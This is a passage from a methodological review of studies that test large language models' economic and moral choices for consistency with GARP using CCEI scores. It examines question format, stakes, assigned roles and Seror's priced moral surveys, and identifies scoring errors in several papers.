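Wang and colleagues summarise each change with a sensitivity score, the share of comparisons with the baseline that show a statistically significant difference. Here six of the eight comparisons did, a score of 75 per cent. But two of those six were small gains by the large models in the social domain, so the score doesn't measure harm.

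Wang and colleagues suggest that the small models did worse because a single prompt gives less support for reasoning in sequence. In a later version of the paper, from October 2025, they also warn that models can overlook information that comes early in a long input. But length alone doesn't explain the difference well, because a model writing its 25th answer has 25 questions and 24 of its own answers in its context in either format. The multi-turn version is slightly longer, because it repeats the request for two numbers in every round.

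The order of the text does differ. In the multi-turn format, each pair of exchange rates comes immediately before the answer, whereas in the single-turn format the model has to find the right pair in an earlier list of 25 nearly identical sentences. The required reply also had no field for the round number, so skipping or repeating an answer would shift all later answers to the wrong budgets.

Such a slip can sharply lower the score of a chooser with perfectly stable preferences. Suppose a model always puts everything on the better asset, and the two assets pay 0.8 and 0.2 dollars per point in one round and the reverse in the next. If the model swaps its two answers, it puts everything on the worse asset both times. That pair alone lowers the CCEI to 0.25 or less, as in the all-or-nothing example for GPT-3.5's menus. The same swap would not affect a model that splits its points equally, because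 its two answers are identical.

Misplaced answers are only a hypothesis, but it would be easy to test. A researcher could ask the model to label each answer with its round number, or to repeat the two rates before choosing. If the scores recovered, the low CCEIs would have come from errors in matching answers to questions, and would be weak evidence about the model's preferences.

Arithmetic is a less likely cause of the single-turn losses, since the sums were the same in both formats. It may still matter in the social domain, where a model might try to give both people the same payoff. At rates of 0.83 and 0.47, that means keeping about 36.2 points, which the model has to calculate without writing anything down.

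### Earlier answers in view

High scores in the multi-turn format also need careful interpretation, because the model may be copying the pattern of its earlier answers. By round 10, the conversation can contain nine examples of the rule it happened to follow in the first round, even if it would have followed a different rule in another conversation.

In the single-turn condition, a language model can still refer to its earlier answers because it writes its reply in order. By the 25th answer, it has the previous 24 to draw on. Comparing the two formats therefore shows the effect of layout but leaves the effect of memory unknown.

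Two checks could distinguish a stable preference from a copied rule. One is to mix choices from different runs, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. The other is to start a new conversation for every round, so the model has no earlier answers to copy from.

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues preregistered a version of the second check with human participants. They planned to assign 300 people to three groups of 100. One group would see all 25 rounds on one page, another would see one round at a time with earlier questions and answers still displayed, and the third would see one round at a time without them. The registry entry gives 15 September as the end date and contains no results. Hiding earlier rounds is a weaker treatment for people than for a model, since people still remember some of their choices.

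The October 2025 version of the paper also classifies the 2023 study as single-turn, which affects how to interpret GPT-3.5's scores. The two teams overlap, which makes the label somewhat more credible. Taken literally, it means that GPT-3.5 could see its earlier answers as it wrote. But the label might instead have been the closest available description of a program that sent each question separately, without any history. In that case, GPT-3.5's consistency would be more impressive than GPT-4o's.

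### Menus, stakes and other changes

The menu of 21 allocations lowered all four of the small models' scores and made no significant difference to the large models. As with the menus given to GPT-3.5, the limited choice could itself lower scores. A utility maximiser would still score at least 0.95 with steps of five points, by the same argument that guaranteed at least 0.9 with steps of ten. All four of the small models' averages are below 0.95, from 0.853 to 0.936, so the coarse menu can't fully explain them.

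Wang and colleagues conclude that progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o eliminated the harm from discrete choices, but the two studies used different menus. Chen and colleagues offered eleven bundles, while the newer menu listed the same divisions of the points, from (0, 100) to (100, 0), in every round, so a model could score 1 by always picking (50, 50). GPT-4o may well be better with menus than GPT-3.5, but only testing both models on the same menu would establish that.

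A larger gap is that Wang and colleagues stated the rates as dollars per point in every condition. They did not test points per dollar, the price framing that produced GPT-3.5's worst result, so we don't know whether GPT-4o and DeepSeek would have performed well with it.

The most revealing of the smaller changes is one that should have made no difference. Wang and colleagues multiplied every exchange rate by 10, 100 or 1,000, so that 0.8 dollars per point became as much as 800. Three of the models were largely unaffected, but Qwen's scores fell as the numbers grew:

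| Rates multiplied by | Qwen, risk | Qwen, social |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| 10 | 0.932 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.899 | 0.968 |
| 1,000 | 0.802 | 0.935 |

Multiplying the rates leaves the logic of the test unchanged. Suppose that in round s the rates are Mₛ and Nₛ, and the chooser puts a points on the first account and b on the second. Buying the same bundle in round t would cost

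a × Mₛ/Mₜ + b × Nₛ/Nₜ points.

A multiplier common to all the rates cancels out of both fractions, so the same 25 answers would have the same CCEI at any stake. Qwen's CCEI must have fallen because its answers changed. Greater caution about large sums can't explain the fall by itself, because the multiplier was the same in all 25 rounds of a run, and a chooser who was equally cautious throughout would still pass. Qwen seems to have reacted to the size of the printed numbers in a way that varied from round to round.

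Wang and colleagues varied temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and found no significant effect on any model's CCEI. Removing the worked example made no significant difference for risk choices, but for social choices it slightly raised GPT-4o's score and lowered DeepSeek's and Qwen's.

Removing the hypothetical payment lowered GPT-4o's CCEI for risk by 0.004 and otherwise had little effect. But the revised risk prompt also replaced the instruction to maximise the payoff with one to find solutions "that you like most", so either edit could have caused the drop. The drop is too small to matter much, but it is consistent with the suspicion that the original instruction helped produce the perfect score.

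### Scores at the ceiling

The clearest result is that the two large models were more robust to format than the two small ones. This is only weak evidence about capability in general, because the four models came from four developers and differences in size can't be separated from differences in training. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper that tested several model families across versions and sizes, also found no single direction of change. More advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. People violate GARP fairly often, so a model that chooses more like a person may not choose more consistently.

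The test can't rank the large models, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek both average 1.000 for risk, the maximum score. These averages are also rounded, so four runs out of 100 could score 0.99 and the average would still be reported as 1.000. The share of runs with no violation would be more informative.

Running more simulations doesn't solve this problem. Wang and colleagues calculated that about 24 runs per condition would be enough to detect a difference of 0.01, but they ran 100. With that many runs, DeepSeek's improvement from 0.999 to 1.000 in the social domain is significant at the 1 per cent level, although it amounts to a tenth of a point in a budget of 100. Varian's argument that economists should judge departures by their economic size applies here.

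The small models' scores differ, but which model scores higher depends on the question format. For risk, Qwen scored higher than Llama in the baseline (0.980 to 0.953), but Llama scored higher with all the rounds in one prompt (0.841 to 0.739). For social choices, Qwen scored higher in the baseline and the single-turn format, and Llama scored higher with the menu. These reversals are consistent with *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which describes revealed-preference results on language models as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

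High scores in every format may also come from a fixed habit, such as always splitting equally, which scores 1 whatever the layout or stake. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested favoured equal splits in games about dividing money, though rewording the game to hide its social context shifted the choices. In a separate set of games, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o offered a stranger exactly half of 100 dollars in all 100 runs. GPT-4o can't have split the points equally in every round of the social budget task, because its baseline score on that task averaged 0.994, just below 1.

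Those games also show that a model can choose consistently within each question format while its preferences differ between formats. They covered sharing money, making and accepting offers, contributing to a common fund, and deciding how many boxes to open when one contains a bomb. Replacing a free choice of number with a list of 21 options significantly changed the models' decisions in 11 of 20 comparisons and affected all four models. On the budget task, the same kind of change had no significant effect on the CCEIs of GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

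Wang and colleagues scored the formats separately, so their CCEIs could not detect a change in preferences between them. Pooling some choices from each format into one data set could reveal such a change. A model with the same preferences throughout would still pass, apart from small violations caused by the menu's steps, but one whose preferences depended on the layout might fail. Harder budgets would also help. Andrews observes that tests with two goods and few budgets could be made much more demanding.

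### Results on newer models

Searches in October 2026 found no CCEI or GARP result on budget choices for any model released since mid-2025. Andrews's August 2026 review of the evidence also includes no budget study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. All the budget scores discussed so far come from models that had to answer immediately.

The closest thing to an exception is *PyGAAMAS*, a software project for testing agents built on language models. Its investment game has the usual structure of 100 points, two assets and 25 rounds, with 30 repetitions at temperature 0. GPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 and a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored a perfect 1.0. Qwen3, Mistral-Small and Mixtral came next. Llama 3 scored between 0.2 and 0.74, and an entry labelled only DeepSeek-R1, apparently an even smaller version, scored between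 0.15 and 0.83. All these models predate mid-2025.

The scores are hard to trust because the project's description treats each asset's return per point as its price. A high return makes an asset cheap, so this inverts the prices. Suppose a model puts all 100 points on A when the returns on A and B are 0.8 and 0.2, and all 100 on B when the returns are reversed. At the supposed prices, it spent 80 each time when the other allocation would have cost 20. The formula treats this as a serious contradiction and gives a CCEI of 0.25, although the model chose the better return both times. A model that always chose the worse asset would score 1, as would one that always split the points equally.

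The models with low scores could therefore have responded sensibly to the returns, while those with perfect scores ignored them. Another formula in the description, taken literally, would give every chooser a score of 1, so the program presumably calculates something else. Until someone checks the code, these numbers shouldn't count as evidence for or against any of the models.

Studies of other kinds of choice have tested newer models. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models against the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the conditions under which choices between gambles maximise expected utility. Andrews reports that they found widespread violations, but substantially fewer in models that used additional reasoning. If additional reasoning also reduced violations in budget choices, it would help most where a model has to convert a price or find the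 right question in a long list. A model can fail at either task even if its preferences are stable.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's choices between pairs of investments fit a single utility function. Each investment is described by its expected return and its standard deviation (a measure of risk). This format avoids the continuous allocation that makes budget questions awkward for small models, but it has no budget line, so a CCEI can't be calculated.

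Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the budget experiments, made the widest recent comparison in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They had 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, choose between pairs of tasks, and then made each model start on the task it had chosen. The tasks included questions from Quora and pieces of professional work. The team measured coherence by how often a model's choices among three options formed a cycle. Cycles became rarer as the models' general capability rose.

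This gives separate information about such cycles, which two-good budget tests can't provide. But fewer cycles don't necessarily mean more stable preferences. Someone who tosses a coin for each of the three pairs produces a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are circular. A model that always picks whichever option comes first produces cycles at the same rate when the order is random. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found a strong bias towards one position in several models. Some of the improvement with capability could therefore come from models being less influenced by the order of the options.

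## Assigned roles and whose preferences are tested

Researchers have varied the role the model plays while answering, as well as the format of the question. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, had a model choose as a biotechnology expert or as an economist, and reports that both roles made its choices far less consistent. Chen et al. and Wang et al. also assigned roles, but found no effect on consistency.

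### Expert roles with very low scores

Wen used OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model. Andrews cites Wen's result, so his review includes one budget study of a reasoning model, although he doesn't name the model.

Wen ran the experiment on OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building agents. Each role was written into the system instructions, the text a model receives before any question. Wen instructed the biotechnology expert to care about safety, ethical compliance and research priorities, and the economist to reason from utility maximisation, game theory and cost–benefit analysis. A basic agent had no speciality. The method section describes one model with different instructions, although elsewhere Wen describes the experts as trained specialists and the basic agent as a simple algorithm. The method section doesn't give the wording of the instructions.

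Each agent completed 100 runs of 25 rounds, dividing 100 points between two products. The first two rows of the table are Wen's summary of the 2023 data.

| Chooser | GARP violations | Mean CCEI | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | 50 | 0.960 | −0.750 |
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | 3 | 0.873 | −0.685 |
| Basic agent | 99 | 0.916 | −0.459 |
| Basic agent, new version | 70 | 0.850 | −0.770 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 | −0.175 |
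| Economist | 100 | 0.298 | −0.369 |

Wen reports no statistical test, but chance is not the main worry. The economist's average score was 0.55 below the weaker basic agent's. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, so the standard error of the difference between two averages of 100 independent runs is at most about 0.07.

The GPT-3.5 row gives a mean CCEI of 0.873, whereas Chen and colleagues reported between 0.997 and 0.999 on the original task. This mean also conflicts with the row's own violation count. If 3 runs out of 100 violated GARP, the other 97 scored 1, so the mean can't be below 0.97.

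The biotechnology expert's row has the same problem. If 88 runs failed, the 12 that passed contribute 0.12 to the mean of 0.127, so the failing runs would average about 0.008. That is impossible on the 2023 budgets. Their exchange rates ran from 0.1 to 1, so no bundle could cost less than a tenth of its original price in another round, and no CCEI could be below 0.1.

If the violation column instead gives the average number of contradictions per run, it doesn't conflict with the counts. But a mean of 0.127 would still require nearly the largest possible contradiction in almost every run, and 25 randomly drawn rounds rarely contain prices that allow one. Random choosers average about 0.72 on such budgets. Either Wen used a much wider range of prices, which the paper doesn't report, or something went wrong in recording or scoring the answers. The answer format is one possible cause. The agents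 could give "the quantity to purchase or the allocation ratio", and a program that mixed up the two would find contradictions the model never made.

The last column also appears to be mislabelled. Wen describes it as the similarity between an agent's decisions and people's, but people score −0.75. That is close to the average correlation between relative prices and relative quantities that Chen and colleagues found for people (−0.74), so the column probably measures the response to prices.

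The relevant comparison for roles is between the experts and the basic agents, because GPT-3.5 was a different model. The violation counts are inconclusive, since the biotechnology expert had fewer violations (88) than the first basic agent (99). The case for an effect therefore depends on the CCEIs, the least credible numbers in the table. Wen also doesn't explain how the new basic agent differs from the old one.

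#### Why special priorities need not violate GARP

Wen's explanation is that a specialist pursues the goals of its field at the expense of economic rationality. In the formal version, an agent chooses x to maximise

αL(S, x) + (1 − α)G(x),

where L measures success within the speciality, S is the degree of specialisation, and G measures economic rationality, including consistency with GARP. As the weight α rises, the agent gives up G for L. One of Wen's examples is an agent that puts too much of its budget into expensive safety equipment.

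An agent that spends every point on safety equipment in every round would pass with a CCEI of 1, because its choices maximise the amount of safety equipment. GARP allows any fixed priorities, however narrow. Consistency is a property of the whole set of choices, so an agent cannot trade it away within a single choice in the way the formula suggests. An expert role would lower the score only if the model applied the role's priorities differently from round to round.

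The abstract adds that the experts deviated more under "high-risk conditions", by which Wen means rounds where the two prices varied more. The table has one score per agent and no breakdown by risk. Even with a breakdown, an equally erratic chooser would tend to score lower in those rounds, because larger price differences allow larger contradictions.

These problems make the study very weak evidence that expert roles make a model incoherent. The experiment is worth repeating with the prompts and raw choices published.

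### Roles that left the scores unchanged

Chen and colleagues made a much smaller change, replacing "human" in GPT-3.5's instruction to act as "a human decision maker" with one of eight descriptions: male or female, a young child or elderly, educated to elementary school or college level, Asian or African American. The CCEI, the correlation with prices and the estimated preferences didn't change significantly.

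Chen and colleagues take GPT-3.5's similar results across demographic roles as some reassurance that the model doesn't make worse decisions for some groups than for others. But GPT-3.5 may have ignored the roles. Scores and preferences did differ between demographic groups among the people in their experiment, so a model that played these roles realistically should have shown some differences. Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that training to prevent offensive answers suppressed these differences. If the role didn't affect the choices at all, the result can't show whether a role that does affect them would also make them less consistent.

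Wang and colleagues come closer to answering that. They used the same eight descriptions, added six occupations, such as mathematician, and compared the CCEI under each with the baseline for four models in two domains. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 112 comparisons showed a significant difference, even at the 10 per cent level.

The same roles did change the models' decisions in the games about sharing, bargaining, contributing and taking risks, where 35.7 per cent of 280 comparisons were significant. Occupations had an effect more often than demographic descriptions (48.3 against 26.3 per cent). Effects were most common when a model had to name the lowest offer it would accept (51.8 per cent) and least common when it decided how much to contribute to a common fund (12.5 per cent).

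These two findings are compatible, because the games measure what a model chooses and the CCEI measures only whether its choices are consistent with each other. A role that makes a model more generous in every round changes its preferences and leaves its CCEI at 1. The wording of the roles differed slightly between the two sets of tasks ("a male decision maker" in one, "a helpful male assistant" in the other), so the comparison isn't exact. The results do show that these models can respond to an assigned role, which was in doubt for GPT-3.5.

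The null result is less precise for the small models. The menu of 21 allocations lowered Llama's social score by 0.032, which was only just significant (p = 0.033). A role that lowered the score by 0.01 or 0.02 would therefore probably have gone unnoticed, although a drop as large as the one Wen reports would have been detected.

### What could explain the conflict

Sample size can't explain it, because all three studies used 100 runs per condition.

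Prompt length is a more plausible explanation, but results from Wang and colleagues count against it. Their instructions for each occupation listed the job's core and supplementary tasks, so the mathematician's mentioned writing research reports and designing encryption systems. This irrelevant material had no detectable effect, even on the two small models, whose scores fell when all 25 questions were in one prompt. Wen's instructions might have been longer still, but length alone would need to have had a far larger effect than it did in Wang's study.

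The instructions differed more in content. Wang and colleagues changed the model's role but not its objective: in the risk task, the mathematician was still told to "maximize your payoff". Wen's biotechnology expert was told to care about safety and ethics, but the products it chose between were labelled A and B, which gave it no information about either concern. A model might then treat A as the safer product in one round and B in the next, which would produce real contradictions. This explanation fits the economist less well, since that role's instructions directly called for utility maximisation and it still scored 0.298.

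The two studies may also have differed in whether the model could see its earlier answers. Wen could start "each round of experiments" in a new conversation. If a round means one of the 25 choices, the model couldn't see how it had interpreted the role before, whereas the models Wang and colleagues tested could copy their earlier answers. The basic agents presumably ran under the same conditions as the agents with roles and scored 0.916 and 0.850, so a lack of memory would have to lower scores mainly when the role was vague.

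An experiment could separate these explanations by testing one model with Wen's expert instructions, with a job description of equal length that states no priorities, and with no role. It would run each condition with and without showing the model the earlier rounds. Until someone does that, a scoring error is at least as likely as any of the other explanations.

### Which choices belong to one decision-maker

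If a model chose differently from round to round because it kept reinterpreting its role, whether that counts as incoherence would depend on whether the choices belong to one decision-maker. GARP applies only to the choices of a single decision-maker. Two people who each satisfy it can easily violate it when their choices are pooled, which is why almost every artificial chooser that Chen and colleagues assembled from different people's answers failed. It is obvious which choices belong to which person, but a language model can answer as a nurse in one conversation and as a trader in the next, so a researcher has to decide which answers to put in the same data set.

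**One conversation** is the narrowest of the usual boundaries. Wang and colleagues calculated a separate CCEI for each run of 25 rounds, with the earlier dialogue in view. Users also encounter a model one conversation at a time, and a contradiction within a conversation is hard to excuse. But a model can score high by copying its earlier answers, and a high score doesn't show whether the model would reveal the same preferences in the next conversation.

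Pooling conversations assumes that a model has the same preferences in each one, which might not be true of some models. In the games, Wang and colleagues gave each model the same prompt 100 times. The average standard deviation of its decisions, as a share of the available range, was 0.030 for DeepSeek, 0.054 for GPT-4o, 0.110 for Qwen and 0.218 for Llama, against 0.231 for people. Separate conversations with Llama therefore differed almost as much as separate people did. Temperature doesn't explain the ranking, since GPT-4o had the highest setting of the four. Pooling is much easier to justify for GPT-4o or DeepSeek than for Llama, although one decision per conversation isn't enough to tell whether Llama had a different stable preference each time or was just erratic.

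A wider boundary is **one role**, with choices pooled from many conversations that use it. This tests whether the model plays the role the same way each time. But most roles are vague. "A human decision maker" could be generous or selfish, so a model that plays a generous human in one conversation and a selfish one in another has followed its instructions both times. A more detailed role reduces this ambiguity, but part of any consistency then comes from the person who wrote the instructions. Wang and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a model given a social identity answers more like an outsider describing that group than like a member of it, so a test of "the economist" tests the model's picture of an economist.

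The widest boundary is **the model across all prompts**. It suits the question of whether training has given a model goals that persist across roles. Passing would be impressive, but failure is ambiguous, because a model that plays both a cautious nurse and a reckless trader well should fail when a researcher pools their choices. The goods may also change with the role. In the social task, one of the two goods is "dollars for yourself", so if the role determines who "yourself" is, the nurse and the trader are choosing between different goods. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a CCEI for choices pooled across roles.

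Andrews recommends the middle option, which is to fix a role for each batch of questions and test consistency within the batch, because it isn't clear that choices made in different roles should agree. The setting can change between batches, from grocery shopping to a retirement portfolio, and GARP applies to each batch separately. Each batch also spans more than one conversation, because his lemma about the CCEI rules out choices that depend on earlier rounds.

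He treats changes of wording differently. If a model answers a reworded version of the same budget problem differently, the resulting violations count against it. By that rule, a researcher should pool GPT-3.5's choices from the two price framings. In practice, it is harder to tell a paraphrase from a new role. Telling a model that it is a careful shopper could be either, and whoever writes the prompts decides which differences in its answers count against it.

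Fixing the role makes sense for a developer who wants an assistant to behave predictably in each job, but it doesn't test whether the model has any preferences independent of its role. A model could get a perfect score in every batch either because its preferences came entirely from the instructions or because one set of goals guided it throughout, and only a comparison across roles would distinguish these cases.

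The baseline in the two larger studies also doesn't show what a model prefers without a role. Wang and colleagues advise researchers to avoid personas unless the research needs them, but the baseline prompt in their budget task, like the one in the 2023 study, had the model act as a human. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek got their near-perfect scores while acting in that role.

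## Nearly forty models on moral questions

The budget tests so far asked models to divide money, points or goods. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the same kind of test to moral judgements. In October 2024 he asked 39 models how far they agreed with five statements, under 160 different constraints, and checked whether one stable set of moral preferences could explain each model's answers. The scale ran from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). According to the statements, it is morally acceptable:

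- to withhold the truth if that prevents emotional harm
- for machines to make morally significant decisions without human intervention if they are more efficient
- to use personal data without consent if society benefits significantly
- to accept some risk of harm to a few people if that saves many lives
- to restrict individual autonomy if that improves overall welfare.

### How a survey answer gets a price

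If a model answers each question only once and without constraints, its answers reveal no trade-offs, so GARP can't be tested. The priced survey method, which Seror set out in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024), repeats the same questions under different constraints. In each round, every question has a price and the total cost of the answers must equal a fixed budget, so changing one answer requires changing at least one other.

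More money is always better, but a higher survey answer is not, since someone whose ideal answer is 3 prefers it to both 2 and 4. The method therefore measures costs from a corner of the answer space, a combination of extreme answers such as 0 to every question. Moving from the corner towards the ideal then counts as getting more. The corner changes from round to round.

Suppose there are only two of the questions, with answers a and b, and a respondent's ideal is (3, 4). In round 1 the corner is (0, 0), the prices are 2 and 1, and the budget is 6. The constraint 2a + b = 6 leaves three whole-number pairs: (1, 4), (2, 2) and (3, 0).

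In round 2 the corner is (5, 0), the prices are 1 and 2, and the budget is again 6. The first answer's distance from the corner is now 5 − a, so the constraint is (5 − a) + 2b = 6, or −a + 2b = 1. The price of a is negative because raising a brings it closer to the corner and frees some of the budget. A respondent who wants a higher b must therefore also accept a higher a. The possible answers are (1, 1), (3, 2) and (5, 3).

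A respondent who picks the answer nearest the ideal chooses (1, 4) in round 1 and (3, 2) in round 2. Choosing (3, 2) in round 1 would have cost 8, and choosing (1, 4) in round 2 would have cost 12. Each was over budget in the round when the respondent chose the other, so the answers satisfy GARP.

Someone else picks (3, 0) in round 1, when (1, 1) would have cost only 3, and (1, 1) in round 2, when (3, 0) would have cost only 2. Each answer is strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP. The CCEI is 3/6 = 0.5, the larger of the two ratios in the cycle.

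A cheaper answer counts as worse than the one the respondent chose. To see why, suppose the ideal lies beyond the budget line as seen from the corner. The cheaper answer lies on the near side, so a straight path from it to the ideal crosses the line. If utility is concave with a single peak, it rises all the way along that path, so the crossing point is better than the cheaper answer. The respondent could have picked the crossing point, so their choice must be at least as good as that point and therefore better than the cheaper answer.

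This fails if the ideal is on the same side of the line as the corner. To avoid this, Seror first asked each model for an unconstrained answer, and switched to the opposite corner whenever that answer would have fallen within the budget. The test therefore relies on the first answer being close to the model's ideal. This rule would have switched 60 of the 160 rounds for Llama 3.2 1B, which answered 0 to all five questions.

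In the July 2026 revision of the theory, the researcher replaces the stated ideal with candidate ideals and counts how many rounds each could explain. In the example, choosing (1, 4) in round 1 means that the ideal (a, b) is either at least as high as (1, 4) on both questions or at most as high on both. Choosing (3, 2) in round 2 means that the ideal is no higher than (3, 2) on one question and no lower on the other. Together, these choices leave two regions where the ideal could lie, one with a between 1 and 3 and b at least 4, and one with a at most 1 and b between 2 and 4. The researcher then applies GARP with every comparison pointing towards the candidate ideal. The score, a Houtman–Maks index, is the largest share of rounds that any single ideal can explain.

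In that revision, Seror decided against using the CCEI because it requires a single natural point to shrink each budget towards, and these budgets have many corners. The objection also applies to his study of language models, which uses the CCEI throughout. A cut of 50 per cent moves the line towards (0, 0) in round 1 and towards (5, 0) in round 2, so the percentage has no clear meaning as a measure of waste.

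### The test against random answers

Five questions give 32 corners. Seror combined each corner with five price lists, each doubling the price of one question, and set the budget at 12. A direct count gives 521 whole-number answers that satisfy each constraint. The program drew 100 of them at random and listed them as numbered options, and the model replied with an option number.

Some models refused or added comments. A version of Mistral Medium described one of its picks as "just a random selection". Seror retried failed requests up to twice and left the round empty if they still failed, so models completed between 125 and 160 constrained rounds.

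He then built 1,000 artificial data sets for each model by picking at random from the same menus. If at most 5 per cent of them had a CCEI as high as the model's, the model passed at the 5 per cent level. Several models always chose "Option 1", and so in effect chose at random, since the order of the options was random.

| Model | CCEI | Share of random data sets scoring as high |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental version) | 0.417 | 0.6% |
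| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.400 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 (0125 preview) | 0.400 | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.389 | 3.5% |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 0.385 | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.333 | 4.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.385 | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.375 | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 | 30.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.267 | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.231 | 88.3% |

The first seven rows list every model that passed at the 5 per cent level, and the other four list a selection of the rest. Two models passed at the 1 per cent level, five more at 5 per cent and two more at 10 per cent. The December 2024 and April 2025 versions of the paper both give these counts, although the full results table lists only 37 models. Passing didn't depend on size in any obvious way, since a model with 1 billion parameters passed and one with 405 billion did worse than most random data sets.

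Seven of the 39 models passed at the 5 per cent level, including at least one from every provider, a point Seror stresses. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed on average. Assuming the tests were independent, seven or more would have passed only about 0.3 per cent of the time, so some of the models were probably more consistent than chance. It is much less clear which ones, because a standard correction for 39 tests would require a p-value of about 0.13 per cent, and the lowest was 0.6 per cent.

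The grouping by provider is also odd, because the "Llama" group includes Qwen and Gemma models, which come from Alibaba and Google. It also includes Mixtral 8x22B, which judging by its name is the same model that passed under Mistral. The Llama entry for Mixtral had a CCEI of 0.316, and 47.8 per cent of random data sets scored at least as high. If the two entries are the same model, it passed the test once and scored about average for random data the other time.

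The paper's formula for the CCEI gives 1 minus the usual index, but its results treat higher scores as better. Most of the scores also don't fit the design as described. If every chosen answer cost 12 and all prices and answers were whole numbers, every ratio in a cycle would be a multiple of 1/12, and so would every CCEI. Only 10 of the 37 scores are. A score of 0.400, for example, isn't possible under that design, so the budgets or the scoring must have differed from the description. The comparison with random data may still be valid if the program scored the models' answers and the random data in the same way.

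### What the models seemed to value

For the seven models that passed at 5 per cent, Seror estimated the utility function

U(q) = −½ Σ aₛ(qₛ − bₛ)²,

where bₛ is the ideal answer to question s and aₛ is how much that question matters. The estimated ideals ran from 2.2 to 3.06, close to the neutral 2.5. The weights, which add up to 1 over the five questions, ran from 0.14 to 0.25. The GPT-4 preview stood out slightly, with ideals of 3.05 for withholding the truth and 3.06 for risking harm to a few. Seror treats these estimates as secondary because all seven models violated GARP, so no utility function of the required kind fits their answers exactly.

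Random answers would produce much the same estimates. Every corner has an opposite corner with the same prices, so before any corners are switched, random answers average 2.5 on every question. The design also treats the five questions alike, so a random chooser would naturally end up with equal weights of 0.2. Neutral ideals with nearly equal weights are therefore poor evidence of moderate moral views.

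This also weakens Seror's suggestion that models may be cautious or censor themselves in their free answers. He found that most of the seven models expressed less agreement in their free answers than in their estimated ideals on three subjects: personal data, autonomy and decisions by machines. Llama 3.2 1B's free answers were all 0, while its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8. But if a model's constrained answers were largely random, its estimated ideals would be near the middle whatever its free answers were.

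#### Grouping the models

To compare the seven models with each other, Seror drew 20 rounds from each and looked for the largest group of models whose pooled answers satisfied GARP at e = 0.333. He set that group aside, found the largest group among the remaining models, and continued until every model had a group. He repeated this procedure 500 times and measured the similarity of two models as the share of repetitions that put them in the same group.

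The two versions of the paper differ in the similarities they report, which range from 59 to 76 per cent in the 2024 version and from 24 to 48 per cent in the 2025 version. In the later version, all pairs among Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen1.5 share the highest value, 48 per cent, and the lowest values all involve Llama 3.2 1B. The average over all pairs in the table is about 35 per cent, though the figure in the text is about 30.

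Seror concludes that the models share a core moral structure because, he says, they all belong to one group in about a quarter of the draws. The pairwise figures don't establish that all the models are grouped together that often, because three models could each share a group with each of the others in a third of the draws without all three ever being together. Seror cautions that any shared structure probably reflects common training data rather than a moral faculty.

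Models in the same group also don't necessarily give similar answers. Seror points out that two models with quite different answers can be jointly consistent, particularly when e is as low as 0.333 and the test ignores every saving smaller than two-thirds of the budget. In the June 2026 version of a paper on the grouping method, *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (2025), he adds that the similarity of any one pair depends on the rule used to form the groups, so it can't serve as a distance between the two models. There is no comparison with random choosers put through the same procedure, so it is unclear whether 35 per cent is high or low.

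A study using a different method gives evidence against a shared core. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave a wide range of models a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. The models differed from one another and from a representative human sample in which foundations they relied on, and these differences grew with capability.

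### Why most models failed

A model fails this test if its CCEI is not clearly better than chance. That could happen because the model has no stable moral preferences, because it couldn't handle the format, or because the test was too weak to detect its preferences.

Seror notes that the format could lower scores, because a menu of 100 options leaves out about four-fifths of the possible answers and a model may not find the one it prefers. He therefore regards the CCEIs as a lower bound on the models' true consistency. That may be right for a model with strong views, but the missing options can't account for the low scores of a model with the neutral preferences he estimated.

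A respondent with an ideal of 2.5 on all five questions, who cares equally about each and always picks the nearest option, would very probably have a CCEI of at least 0.75, while the best model in the study scored 0.417. Of the 521 possible answers in a round, the 39 nearest to this ideal contain no 0s or 5s and at most two 1s or 4s. A random menu of 100 almost always includes at least one of these, and the chance that all 160 menus do is about 97 per cent. If they all do, every answer the respondent picks costs at least 9, measured from any corner, so no ratio in any cycle can be below 9/12, or 0.75.

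Occasional misreadings wouldn't explain the gap either. Any cycle that includes a correctly read round has at least one ratio of 0.75 or more, so only a cycle made up entirely of misread rounds, which takes at least two, can bring the CCEI below 0.75. A model with stable neutral values would have to misread the menus often to score around 0.4.

GPT-4o averaged at least 0.994 on ordinary budgets, where it had to read two exchange rates, but on the moral questions 30 per cent of random data sets matched its score. Its moral preferences could be less stable than its preferences over money, but the harder format is at least as plausible a reason. Each moral prompt contained 100 nearly identical lists of five numbers, and the model had to weigh them against five statements and reply with only an option number. A researcher could test this explanation by using the same menus with an explicit goal,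 such as picking the option closest to 3 on every question. If a model failed that test, its failure on the moral version would not be evidence about its values.

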